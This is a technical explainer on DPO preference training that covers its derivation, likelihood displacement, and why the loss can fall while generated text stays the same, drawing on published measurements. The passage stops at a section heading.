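# Why Preference Losses Such as DPO Can Fall Without Changing What a Model Does: Limits of Expressiveness and Failures of Optimisation

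## Preference losses, token log-probabilities and three ways training can fail

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for adjusting a language model to judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to the reinforcement learning that developers had used until then. It did well in their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the reinforcement-learning baseline. Developers still use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert names Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the 2025 models that went through a DPO stage, though he regards the method as a way to get a solid model, not the best one.

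Like most machine learning methods, DPO lowers a loss, a number computed from the model's parameters and stored data, in this case pairs of finished responses. Developers want to change the responses that the model writes itself. A lower loss often comes with that change, as it did in the Reddit experiment, but doesn't guarantee it.

### From text to log-probabilities

A language model is a function that takes a text and returns a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, describe the computation in two parts. A neural network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. The model also holds one vector $w_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector, and the inner product of $w_v$ with $h$ is that token's score. The softmax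 function then turns scores into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid \text{text}) = \frac{\exp(w_v \cdot h)}{\sum_u \exp(w_u \cdot h)}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Any probability that one token gains must come from the others.

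The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability (natural logarithms throughout) is a sum:

$$\ln \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_k \ln \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, also called the policy in this literature, and $y_{<k}$ are the tokens before position $k$. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is their product, 0.1, and its log-probability is −2.3.

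When a training program scores a stored response in this way, it feeds the model the stored tokens before each position, even if the model would have written different ones. Practitioners call this teacher forcing. During generation, each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one. A model can therefore learn to give a much higher probability to the tenth token of a stored response and still never write the first nine. Lambert points out that DPO training involves no generation at all. From here on, a model's behaviour means the text it generates.

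### Preference pairs and the two-stage method

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a dispreferred response $y^-$. The responses may come from the model being trained or from other models, and the labels may come from people or, in most recent DPO work, from a strong language model.

To learn from such pairs one needs an account of how preferences arise, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Each response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a rater picks the first of two responses depends only on the difference:

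$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points estimates the chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 means 73% of judgements go to the better response, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they must choose A over C 88% of the time. If they actually choose A over C only 73% of the time, no assignment of rewards fits, even though everyone ranks the three A, B, C. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) use such three-way comparisons to build a measure of misfit, which is zero exactly when the preferences follow the model.

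Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. They then have the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and use a reinforcement-learning algorithm to raise the scores, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues identify two approximations in this procedure. The first is that rewards for single responses can stand in for pairwise preferences, and the second is that the reward model remains accurate on text unlike its training data. DPO avoids the second approximation but still relies on the first.

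### How the DPO loss follows from the RLHF objective

The derivation starts from the second stage of RLHF. Given a reward function $r$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the task is to find the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

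Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into the task of minimising the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution, which is the reference model reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. For each prompt, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \ln Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the solution.

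That conclusion holds only if $\pi$ is free to equal $\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues say so in their appendix, where they maximise over "a general non-parametric policy class". Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call this the tabular assumption, meaning that the model has a separately adjustable probability for every prompt-response pair. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are such pairs, so its trainable parameters can produce only a small set of distributions, called its policy class. This set shrinks further when developers train only some of the weights. If $\pi^*$ lies outside the policy class, the formula for $\pi^*$ does not describe the best available model.

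Granting the assumption, one can solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is very expensive even to estimate, but it drops out at the next step. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the two copies of $\beta \ln Z(x)$ cancel. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in log-probabilities of the two responses. The last step puts the trainable model $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and chooses $\theta$ to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Write the log-ratio margin, the growth since the reference model in the gap between the two log-probabilities, as

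$$m_\theta = \big[\ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \ln \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big] - \big[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

and the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\big]$$

with the average running over the preference pairs. The quantity $\beta \ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a single response is its implicit reward.

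This last step again assumes an unrestricted model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality if the reference model gives every response a positive probability. Every reward function is then the implicit reward of some distribution, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. But that distribution may not belong to the policy class, which is the starting point for the theorems about restricted classes.

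Training begins at the reference model itself, so $m_\theta$ is zero for every pair and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$, whatever the data. From there training follows the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta\, m_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A gradient descent step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the dispreferred one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$ gives a pair more weight the further the model is from the recorded preference. It starts at 0.5 and, at $\beta = 0.1$ (the default in the original code), falls to 0.27 when the margin reaches 10 and rises to 0.73 when the margin reaches −10. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model's text could degenerate. The reference model's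 log-probabilities are constants, so they affect the gradient only through this weight. Because the bracket contains a difference, the loss can fall while the preferred response loses probability. A later section examines this effect, called likelihood displacement.

Many variants change the loss by a line or so, and three of them recur in the evidence:

- Identity preference optimisation (IPO), also from Azar and colleagues, penalises the squared distance between the margin $m_\theta$ and a fixed target, where DPO rewards ever larger margins.
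- Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied to human preferences, penalises a pair only while the plain log-probability gap is below a threshold, and adds a term that keeps the probability of some target text high.
- Simple preference optimisation, from *SimPO* (2024), drops the reference model and compares the two responses by average log-probability per token, with a target margin.

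*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains IPO's fixed target as a guard against DPO's tendency to end in near-deterministic policies. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) presents SimPO's reward as a way to align the training signal with the likelihoods that govern generation. But all four losses depend on the parameters only through the log-probabilities of tokens in stored text.

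### Three failures and a shortage of data

Suppose developers want a model to answer briefly. They collect pairs of answers in which the shorter answer is preferred, train the model on them with DPO, and find that its answers are as long as before. Several different failures could explain this.

In an objective mismatch, training lowers the loss as it should, but a low loss does not imply the wanted behaviour. In the example, the long stored answers have become much less probable than the short ones, but the model now writes other long answers that appear in no pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves for IPO that if the reference model favours the dispreferred response by more than the target margin, a model with a loss of exactly zero still gives that response the higher probability.

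Zhao and colleagues saw something close to the example in practice. They trained a summarising model with SLiC on human-labelled pairs of summaries written by other models. The loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer without levelling off, which the loss alone would not have revealed. Training converged when they used the same kind of loss on pairs sampled from the model itself, so they suspected that the problem came from using other models' summaries rather than from the loss formula. The training here was not meant to make summaries shorter, and the best checkpoint from the unstable run still beat the human-written references 83% of the time, according to a ranking model.

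A capacity limit is a failure that would remain under perfect optimisation, because no setting of the trainable parameters gives the desired result. For example, developers may want a model to stop after two sentences but have frozen nearly all its weights, and no setting of the remaining few makes the end-of-response token likely at that point. Even a very large model can have a capacity limit, because the limit depends on what the trainable parameters can change.

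In an optimisation failure, the policy class contains a setting with lower loss, but training does not reach it. For example, some setting of the weights would make the model answer briefly, but the learning rate was too small, the run stopped too early, or the gradient led elsewhere.

The fourth source of trouble is finite data. The parameters that best fit the collected pairs are not the ones that would best fit all the pairs that could have been collected. If the short answers in a small dataset all happen to begin with "Yes", the model may learn to begin with "Yes" but still write long answers.

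Theoretical papers often use the term misspecification, which can refer to more than one of the failures listed here. It means that no model under consideration can reproduce the preferences that generated the data. Gopalan and colleagues study the case where the policy class is too small, which is a capacity limit. Wills and colleagues study the case where the preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, as in the triangle of A, B and C. Adding parameters does not fix the second case, so it is better to treat it as a defect of the objective.

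Wills and colleagues also combine most of these quantities in a single inequality. It bounds the excess loss, which is the amount by which a trained model's expected loss on fresh pairs exceeds the lowest that any predictor could attain. The bound is the sum of four parts: a capacity term that vanishes as the network grows, a term for violations of the Bradley–Terry model that does not, an estimation term for the finite sample, and an optimisation error for a training run that stops short of the minimum. The proof covers a class of simple feed-forward networks with bounded outputs, not transformers. Because the inequality gives only an upper bound, one cannot use it to work out how much each part contributes to an observed loss. The sum also leaves out objective mismatch. A small excess loss guarantees that the margin has the right sign on nearly as many pairs as is possible for any predictor,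 but Wills and colleagues state explicitly that this does not establish better generated responses.

### One loss value, several explanations

A run at $\beta = 0.1$ can level off at a loss of 0.60 on fresh pairs for several reasons. If raters disagree, so that each preference label goes the expected way only 71% of the time, 0.60 is the lowest expected loss any predictor can reach. The model then has a margin of about 9 on every pair and nothing left to learn. If the raters are unanimous, the same loss can come from a margin of about 2 on every pair in a run that needs more training. It can also come from a model whose few trainable parameters can separate some pairs only at the expense of others, in which case longer training will not help. A model that has fitted accidents of a small dataset could also have this loss.

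Comparing the loss on the training pairs with the loss on fresh pairs reveals the last of these, since only a model that has fitted accidents of its data does much better on the pairs it trained on. Asking several raters about the same pair gives an estimate of the label noise. Neither check distinguishes an unfinished run from a capacity limit, which requires showing whether a better setting of the same parameters exists. In all of these cases, the model's answers may have become shorter, become longer or stayed the same length, because 0.60 is an average over stored responses. Developers have to generate new answers and measure them to find out.

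## How the loss can fall while the outputs stay the same: arithmetic and measurements

Any parameter change that raises the log-ratio margin $m_\theta$ lowers the DPO loss, even if the text the model generates barely changes.

### Two pairs worked through

Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a pair of long responses. The reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −180 and the dispreferred one −175. After training, the values are −185 and −205. The gap between them has gone from −5 to +20, so the margin is 25 and the loss is

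$$-\ln \sigma(0.1 \times 25) = \ln(1 + e^{-2.5}) \approx 0.079,$$

down from 0.693. Yet the preferred response has become about 148 times less probable, a case of likelihood displacement, and its probability is now below $10^{-80}$. Such values are ordinary for text of any length: a response of 120 tokens has a log-probability of −180 if the model gives each token a probability of about 0.22. Nobody will ever see the model sample either response, before training or after.

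The rest of the distribution need not change detectably. Before training, the two responses together held less than $10^{-75}$ of the total probability. If we lowered both to their new values and spread the released probability over all other responses in proportion to their existing probabilities, no feasible amount of sampling could distinguish the resulting model from the reference model. A real network can't do this exactly because its responses share parameters, so lowering the probability of one text changes the probability of similar texts. DPO training affects behaviour through this side effect, but the loss contains no term for it.

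Now suppose the two responses are single tokens, "Yes" and "No", with "Yes" preferred. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.20 and 0.70, and the trained model gives them 0.35 and 0.55. The log-probability gap has gone from −1.25 to −0.45, so the margin is 0.80, and the loss has fallen only to 0.654. Whether the model's behaviour has changed depends on how the text is generated. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, produces "No" both before and after training, while sampling from the model's probabilities now produces "Yes" 35% of the time, up from 20%.

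If training continued until "Yes" had a probability of 0.89 and "No" 0.01, the answer would have reversed almost completely, but the loss would still be 0.447. The long pair's loss was much lower, at 0.079, even though the output may not have visibly changed. The difference comes from length. A margin of 25 nats (a nat is one unit of natural log-probability, a factor of about 2.7 in probability) takes only about 0.2 nats per token over 120 tokens, whereas in a one-token pair the whole margin must come from a single token. So we cannot use the loss to estimate even roughly how much behaviour has changed unless we know what the pairs look like.

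### Ranking accuracy, reward accuracy and win rate

Researchers measure success in preference training in three ways, and the two examples show that these measures can give different results. In the last row of the table, we assume that the judge shares the preferences in the data.

| Measure | Success means | Long pair | One-token pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | The model gives $y^+$ a higher probability than $y^-$ | Wrong before training, right after | Wrong before and after |
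| Reward accuracy | The margin $m_\theta$ is positive | Right after training | Right after training |
| Win rate | A judge prefers the model's new text to a baseline's | Possibly unchanged | Better under sampling, unchanged under greedy decoding |

Reward accuracy is the measure closest to the loss, since a pair's loss is below 0.693 exactly when its margin is positive. Even so, the average loss can fall while most margins turn negative. Suppose training produces a margin of 50 on a fifth of the pairs and −1 on the rest. At $\beta = 0.1$, the average loss is 0.60, but reward accuracy is only 20%. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs with a loss of 0.693 or more is at most the average loss divided by 0.693. An average of 0.60 therefore allows up to 87% of pairs to have zero or negative margins, and an average of 0.10 allows up to 14%.

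The reference model has no reward accuracy, because its margin against itself is zero on every pair. This makes comparisons before and after training easy to get wrong. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for generating advertising videos, reports an average preference accuracy of 50.2% for a supervised model and 57.4% after DPO. The first figure is a ranking accuracy, computed from plain likelihoods, and the second is a reward accuracy, so the ranking accuracy could have stayed the same.

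Reward accuracy on the training distribution also does not carry over to other preferences. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models across diverse preferences, includes the implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, an open model whose training included DPO. This implicit reward ranks the right response higher in 55.4% of pairs, compared with 70.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a separately trained reward model of similar size.

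Win rate is the only one of the three that involves generation, which makes it the closest to what developers want and the hardest to compare between papers. It changes with the judge, the baseline, the decoding settings and the training details. Two papers discussed below train Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on the same preference dataset and evaluate it on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares its answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They report win rates of 24.6% and 47.5%, so it is safer to compare win rates within a paper than between papers.

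### The loss at which a ranking flips

Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove exactly how low the loss on a pair must go before the model ranks it correctly, in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Suppose the reference model favours the dispreferred response by $c$ nats:

$$c = \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

Write $g_\theta = \ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \ln \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$ for the trained model's own gap. The margin is then $g_\theta + c$, and the loss on the pair is $-\ln \sigma(\beta(g_\theta + c))$. This expression falls strictly as $g_\theta$ rises, and at $g_\theta = 0$ it equals $-\ln \sigma(\beta c)$. The loss is therefore at or below that value exactly when $g_\theta \geq 0$, which is the condition for a correct ranking, counting a tie as correct:

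$$\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \geq \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \iff \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x, y^+, y^-) \leq -\ln \sigma(\beta c)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the threshold falls quickly as the reference model's error grows. The table's last column gives $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$, the factor that weights the pair in the gradient, when the pair flips.

| Reference model's error $c$ (nats) | Loss at which the ranking flips | Gradient weight there |
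|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (the one-token pair) | 0.632 | 0.47 |
| 5 (the long pair) | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, $c$ is negative and the threshold lies above 0.693, so any positive margin preserves the ranking.

Errors of 50 nats or more do occur. Chen and colleagues give an example from the hardest training pairs for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. A user thanks the assistant and says he will check a review site. The preferred reply is a long paragraph about choosing a VPN, and the dispreferred reply is "You're welcome." The reference model assigns the short reply a log-probability 457.6 nats higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ before the ranking flipped. The pair's loss after training, averaged over three runs, was 3.05, so the model had moved away from the recorded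 preference.

Most of that gap comes from length, since any particular long paragraph is far less probable than a stock phrase. A model isn't necessarily a worse assistant because it gives "You're welcome." the higher probability. The usual remedy is to compare average log-probability per token, but Chen and colleagues point out that no standard decoding method samples text according to these averages. They report both the total and per-token comparisons and don't propose either as a measure of model quality.

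### How often training corrects a ranking

The theorem gives the condition for correcting a pair. To measure how often DPO corrects pairs in practice, Chen and colleagues used it to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the better of two chatbot replies. They trained each model with three random seeds and searched over learning rates, batch sizes and, for the two smaller models, values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. They then followed 1,000 training pairs, grouped by whether the reference model and the current model each ranked them correctly.

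The loss fell steadily, mostly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. In the Pythia run presented in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time validation loss reached its lowest point. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only much later, when the model was overfitting. The pairs came from the training set, so a shift to unfamiliar data cannot explain the result.

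DPO also barely changed ranking accuracy in two published models. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, where four people judged each pair, Tulu-2-7B's accuracy went from 53.2% before DPO to 53.4% after when measured with per-token probabilities, and from 41.9% to 42.1% with whole-response probabilities. Zephyr 7B's accuracy went from 54.5% to 54.3% per token, and from 41.5% to 42.1% for whole responses.

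Chen and colleagues compare such figures with an ideal. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y^+$, the expected DPO loss on the pair is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m_\theta) = \alpha$. Solving for the model's gap gives

$$g^* = -c + \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Perfectly optimising the RLHF objective leads to the same formula. The share of pairs with $g^* > 0$ is an idealised ranking accuracy. Measured per token, its median over five values of $\beta$ is 97% for Tulu-2-DPO-7B, while the observed accuracy is 53%. For whole responses, the corresponding figures are 99% and 42%.

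The size of this gap is uncertain. The formula describes whole-response probabilities, which are what DPO trains, so applying it to per-token averages no longer gives the optimum of the DPO loss. The whole-response ideal is also doubtful, for a different reason. The calculation treats a unanimous vote of four as a preference of roughly 99.9%, so at $\beta = 10$, the largest value tried, the formula changes the log-probability difference between two responses by at most 0.69 nats. The reported minimum of 91% would then require about half of all pairs to have been misranked by less than 0.69 nats, which seems unlikely for whole responses. The before-and-after comparison of Tulu and Zephyr doesn't rely on this ideal and is stronger evidence that DPO left rankings unchanged.

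All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. More recent work measures the reference model's own errors, which make flipping hard. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, computed the reference gap for three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a large set of responses judged by GPT-4. Better-trained versions misranked fewer pairs, but even one already trained with SimPO, whose loss directly rewards the right order, misranked about 45%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, measured the gap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs built from its own outputs and found a standard deviation of 46.7 nats across pairs.

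A spread that wide explains much of why so few rankings flip. Suppose the gaps are roughly normal with this standard deviation and a mean of +5 nats, which matches the share of misranked pairs that Yang and colleagues measured. If training gave every pair a margin of 5 at $\beta = 0.1$, the average loss would drop from 0.693 to 0.474, but only about 9% of the misranked pairs would change order, because the rest start too far below zero. This calculation is for a different model and dataset from the Pythia run, but its result is close to what that run showed, without assuming that anything went wrong in training.

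### Relative and absolute preference

Whether an uncorrected ranking is a failure depends on what DPO is meant to do, since the formula for $g^*$ implies that DPO's own optimum often leaves rankings as they are. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model moves 4 nats from the reference model towards the preferred response if 60% of raters prefer it, 11 nats if 75% do and 22 nats if 90% do. If the reference model favours the dispreferred response by 30 nats and 90% of raters disagree with it, the optimal model still favours that response by 8 nats. This follows from the penalty on moving away from the reference model, which DPO inherits from RLHF.

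Yang and colleagues treat this as a flaw in DPO. They distinguish an absolute preference, where the trained model gives $y^+$ the higher probability, from a relative one, where it only favours $y^+$ more than the reference model did. Between the two lies a set of models that satisfy the relative condition and violate the absolute one:

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\pi : g_{\text{ref}} < g_\pi < 0\}$$

Here $g_{\text{ref}} = -c$ is the reference model's gap. The trained model in the one-token example belongs to $\mathcal{U}$. Its loss has fallen because its gap is −0.45, up from the reference model's −1.25, but its ranking is still wrong because the gap is still negative.

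In their main theorem, Yang and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum ranks every recorded pair correctly, that is, if $g_{\text{ref}} > -\Delta r/\beta$ for every pair, where $\Delta r$ is the true difference in reward. Chen and colleagues' result that both methods share one optimum relies on a different assumption about the labels. They assume that the data contain the true proportion of raters on each side, which gives the loss a finite minimum at $g^*$, whether $g^*$ is positive or negative. Yang and colleagues consider a pair recorded in one direction only, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and DPO has no finite optimum.

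But that holds for every pair with a one-sided label, including pairs that satisfy the condition in the theorem, where the RLHF optimum is also finite. For a model that can represent any distribution, whether the two methods agree therefore depends on whether the labels reflect how much raters actually disagree, not on the reference model's ranking. This objection doesn't affect the set $\mathcal{U}$, which doesn't depend on any claim about optima.

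The same caution applies to their main finding, that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition at $\beta = 0.1$, because the average $\Delta r/\beta$ in their calculation is only 0.20 nats. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to raters who pick the preferred response 50.5% of the time, so the 45.5% is in effect the share of pairs that the reference model misranks. If raters agreed on 90% of judgements, the normal approximation used above would give a share of violations nearer 28%.

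Cho, a co-author of the ranking study, reached a similar view of relative preference in *Continued musing on DPO* by simplifying the loss. Cho replaced the logistic curve with a hinge, which is zero once the trained model's gap reaches the reference model's gap and rises in a straight line below that point. If the reference model misranks a pair, the trained model can therefore keep the wrong order with zero loss. If the reference model ranks the pair correctly, the loss is zero only when the trained model keeps at least the same gap. Cho concluded that most of the learning in DPO comes from pairs the reference model already ranks correctly, and suspected that DPO's success owes more to luck, tuning and early stopping than to its stated rationale.

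The point about what counts as success also holds for real DPO, but the account of how learning starts does not. A model initialised at the reference starts with a DPO loss of 0.693 and a gradient weight of 0.5 on every pair, however badly the reference model ranks that pair. With the hinge, the same model has zero loss and learns almost nothing, and Cho expected the DPO loss to start close to zero too. Yang and colleagues prove that DPO approaches the hinge as $\beta$ goes to infinity, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is far from that limit.

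Yuan and colleagues call it premature satisfaction when the gradient weight fades while the ranking is still wrong. In their example, with $\beta = 1$, the reference gap is −3 and the trained model's gap is −1, and the weight has already fallen to 0.12. At $\beta = 0.1$ the same pair would have a weight of 0.45, and the effect would hardly matter. It matters for errors of tens of nats, where the weight is close to zero long before the ranking flips. The gradient still points the right way, so Yang and colleagues overstate the case when they describe policies as trapped in $\mathcal{U}$. Training there is so slow that a run of ordinary length ends before the policy leaves.

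### Does correcting more rankings improve the text?

If uncorrected rankings limit how well models write, a loss that pushes harder on misranked pairs should produce better text. Several groups have tried such losses, with mixed results.

Yuan and colleagues changed the DPO loss to treat the reference model's gap as zero whenever that model misranks a pair, so the gradient weight stays above one half until the trained model ranks the pair correctly. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. Yang and colleagues used the same change as a baseline and obtained a win rate of 17.9% on AlpacaEval 2, against 28.4% for their own method. They give no result for ordinary DPO with the same reference model and judge, so their baseline neither confirms nor refutes the improvement that Yuan and colleagues report.

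Their own method, constrained preference optimisation, subtracts an offset from the scaled margin so that a pair needs a larger margin to reach a given loss. In their main experiment, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 24.6% to 25.2%, and the Arena-Hard win rate from 28.9% to 32.6%. A theorem guarantees that the method's optimum ranks every training pair correctly when the offset is large enough. This guarantee applies to the experiment only if training used the offset in the formula, which contains the inverse of each response's probability under the reference model. For a whole-response probability such as $e^{-180}$, that inverse has more than 70 digits, so the trained version presumably uses an offset on some other scale.

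They also deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. This raised the share of misranked pairs to 53%, 57% and 60%. They then ran DPO and constrained preference optimisation on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, compared with 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for constrained preference optimisation. The share of training pairs in $\mathcal{U}$ rose early in training under both methods, then dropped quickly under constrained preference optimisation and stayed higher under DPO. This is the best evidence in the paper that the starting ranking matters for generated text. But fine-tuning on bad responses also teaches a model to write bad responses, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the ranking errors.

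*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and produced better text. Its loss gives less weight to pairs with a negative margin and the most weight to pairs with a margin near zero. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 47.5% to 49.8%, and from 48.2% to 54.7% after adjustment for length. On a Mistral 7B model the unadjusted rate rose from 18.6% to 20.1%. When Liu and colleagues emphasised pairs with negative margins instead, the results were worse than DPO's. However, the two variants also differ in strength. They multiplied the loss by $p^{0.05}$ to favour correct pairs and by $(1-p)^1$ to favour incorrect ones, where $p = \sigma(\beta m_\theta)$. At the start of training, where $p = 0.5$, the first factor reduces the loss by about 3% and the second halves it.

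These results also don't directly contradict those of Yuan and colleagues. Liu and colleagues count a pair as incorrect when its margin is negative, which is how reward accuracy is measured, whereas Yuan and colleagues intervene when the reference model ranks the pair incorrectly. Even a pair that the reference model misranks by 40 nats starts with a margin of zero, near the peak of Liu and colleagues' weighting.

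### When the text improves and when it gets worse

Ordinary DPO often improves generated text while doing little to correct how a model ranks stored responses. In the main experiment of Yang and colleagues, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 14.2% to 24.6% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 19.2% to 28.9%. Nearly half the preference pairs had started in the wrong order, many by too much for a typical margin to reverse. Text generation depends on choices between fairly probable tokens, so raising a token's probability from 0.20 to 0.35 at a few points can change an answer considerably. But the ranking of two stored responses depends on sums of log-probabilities over hundreds of tokens, where large initial differences outweigh these shifts.

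Loss and behaviour stay closest when the stored responses resemble the choice that the model will face. For example, *The Value Axis* (2026) used DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ to train a small set of added weights on Qwen3-8B for each of 50 items, such as a bolt cutter, so that the model would choose that item from four or five options. On 160 prompts with unfamiliar alternatives, the average rate of choosing the preferred item rose from 27% to 88%. Neither the loss formula nor the modest number of trainable weights prevented a large change in behaviour here.

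With open-ended answers, ranking accuracy and win rate can rise together at first and then diverge. Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia 2.8B through DPO training and had GPT-4 compare 500 of its responses with those of the reference model at successive checkpoints. Both measures rose early on, but as the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling at that stage, so this was objective mismatch rather than overfitting in the usual sense.

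In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's term in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. At zero, every ranking flips when its loss reaches 0.693, however wrong the reference model was. Larger factors keep the trained model closer to the reference model. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when the factor was 1.25 or more. The reference term makes wrong rankings harder to correct, but it also seems to keep rankings informative about generated text. Chen and colleagues speculate that optimising the margin too much, far from the reference model, damages abilities acquired in pretraining.

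A three-response example in *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows one way this can happen. Raters slightly prefer $a$ to $b$ and strongly prefer both to $c$. The reference model produces only $a$ and $b$, with $a$ more probable, and the preference data come from its own samples, so $c$ never appears in a pair. As an illustration, suppose the reference probabilities of $a$ and $b$ are 0.6 and 0.4, and training changes them to 0.0099 and 0.0001, with the remaining 0.99 going to $c$. The margin between $a$ and $b$ is then 4.2, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has fallen to 0.505. The model still correctly ranks $a$ above $b$, the only pair in the data, but it now produces $c$, the worst response, 99% of the time.

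The explicit KL penalty in RLHF would rule out this outcome, because the KL divergence is infinite when a model produces something to which the reference model gives probability zero. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so for real models the penalty would be large but finite. The DPO loss has no such penalty on $c$. It depends on the model only through the ratio of the two probabilities in the pair, so 0.0099 and 0.0001 give the same loss as 0.99 and 0.01.

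## Which parameter edits can lower the loss

In the example with responses $a$, $b$ and $c$, the model could move 99% of its probability to $c$ without changing the loss, because $c$ appears in no pair. Many other changes to a model also leave the loss unchanged. Basic calculus is enough to identify them and to derive the condition that a parameter edit (any change to the trainable parameters, whether by training or by hand) must meet to lower the loss.

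### From the loss back to the parameters

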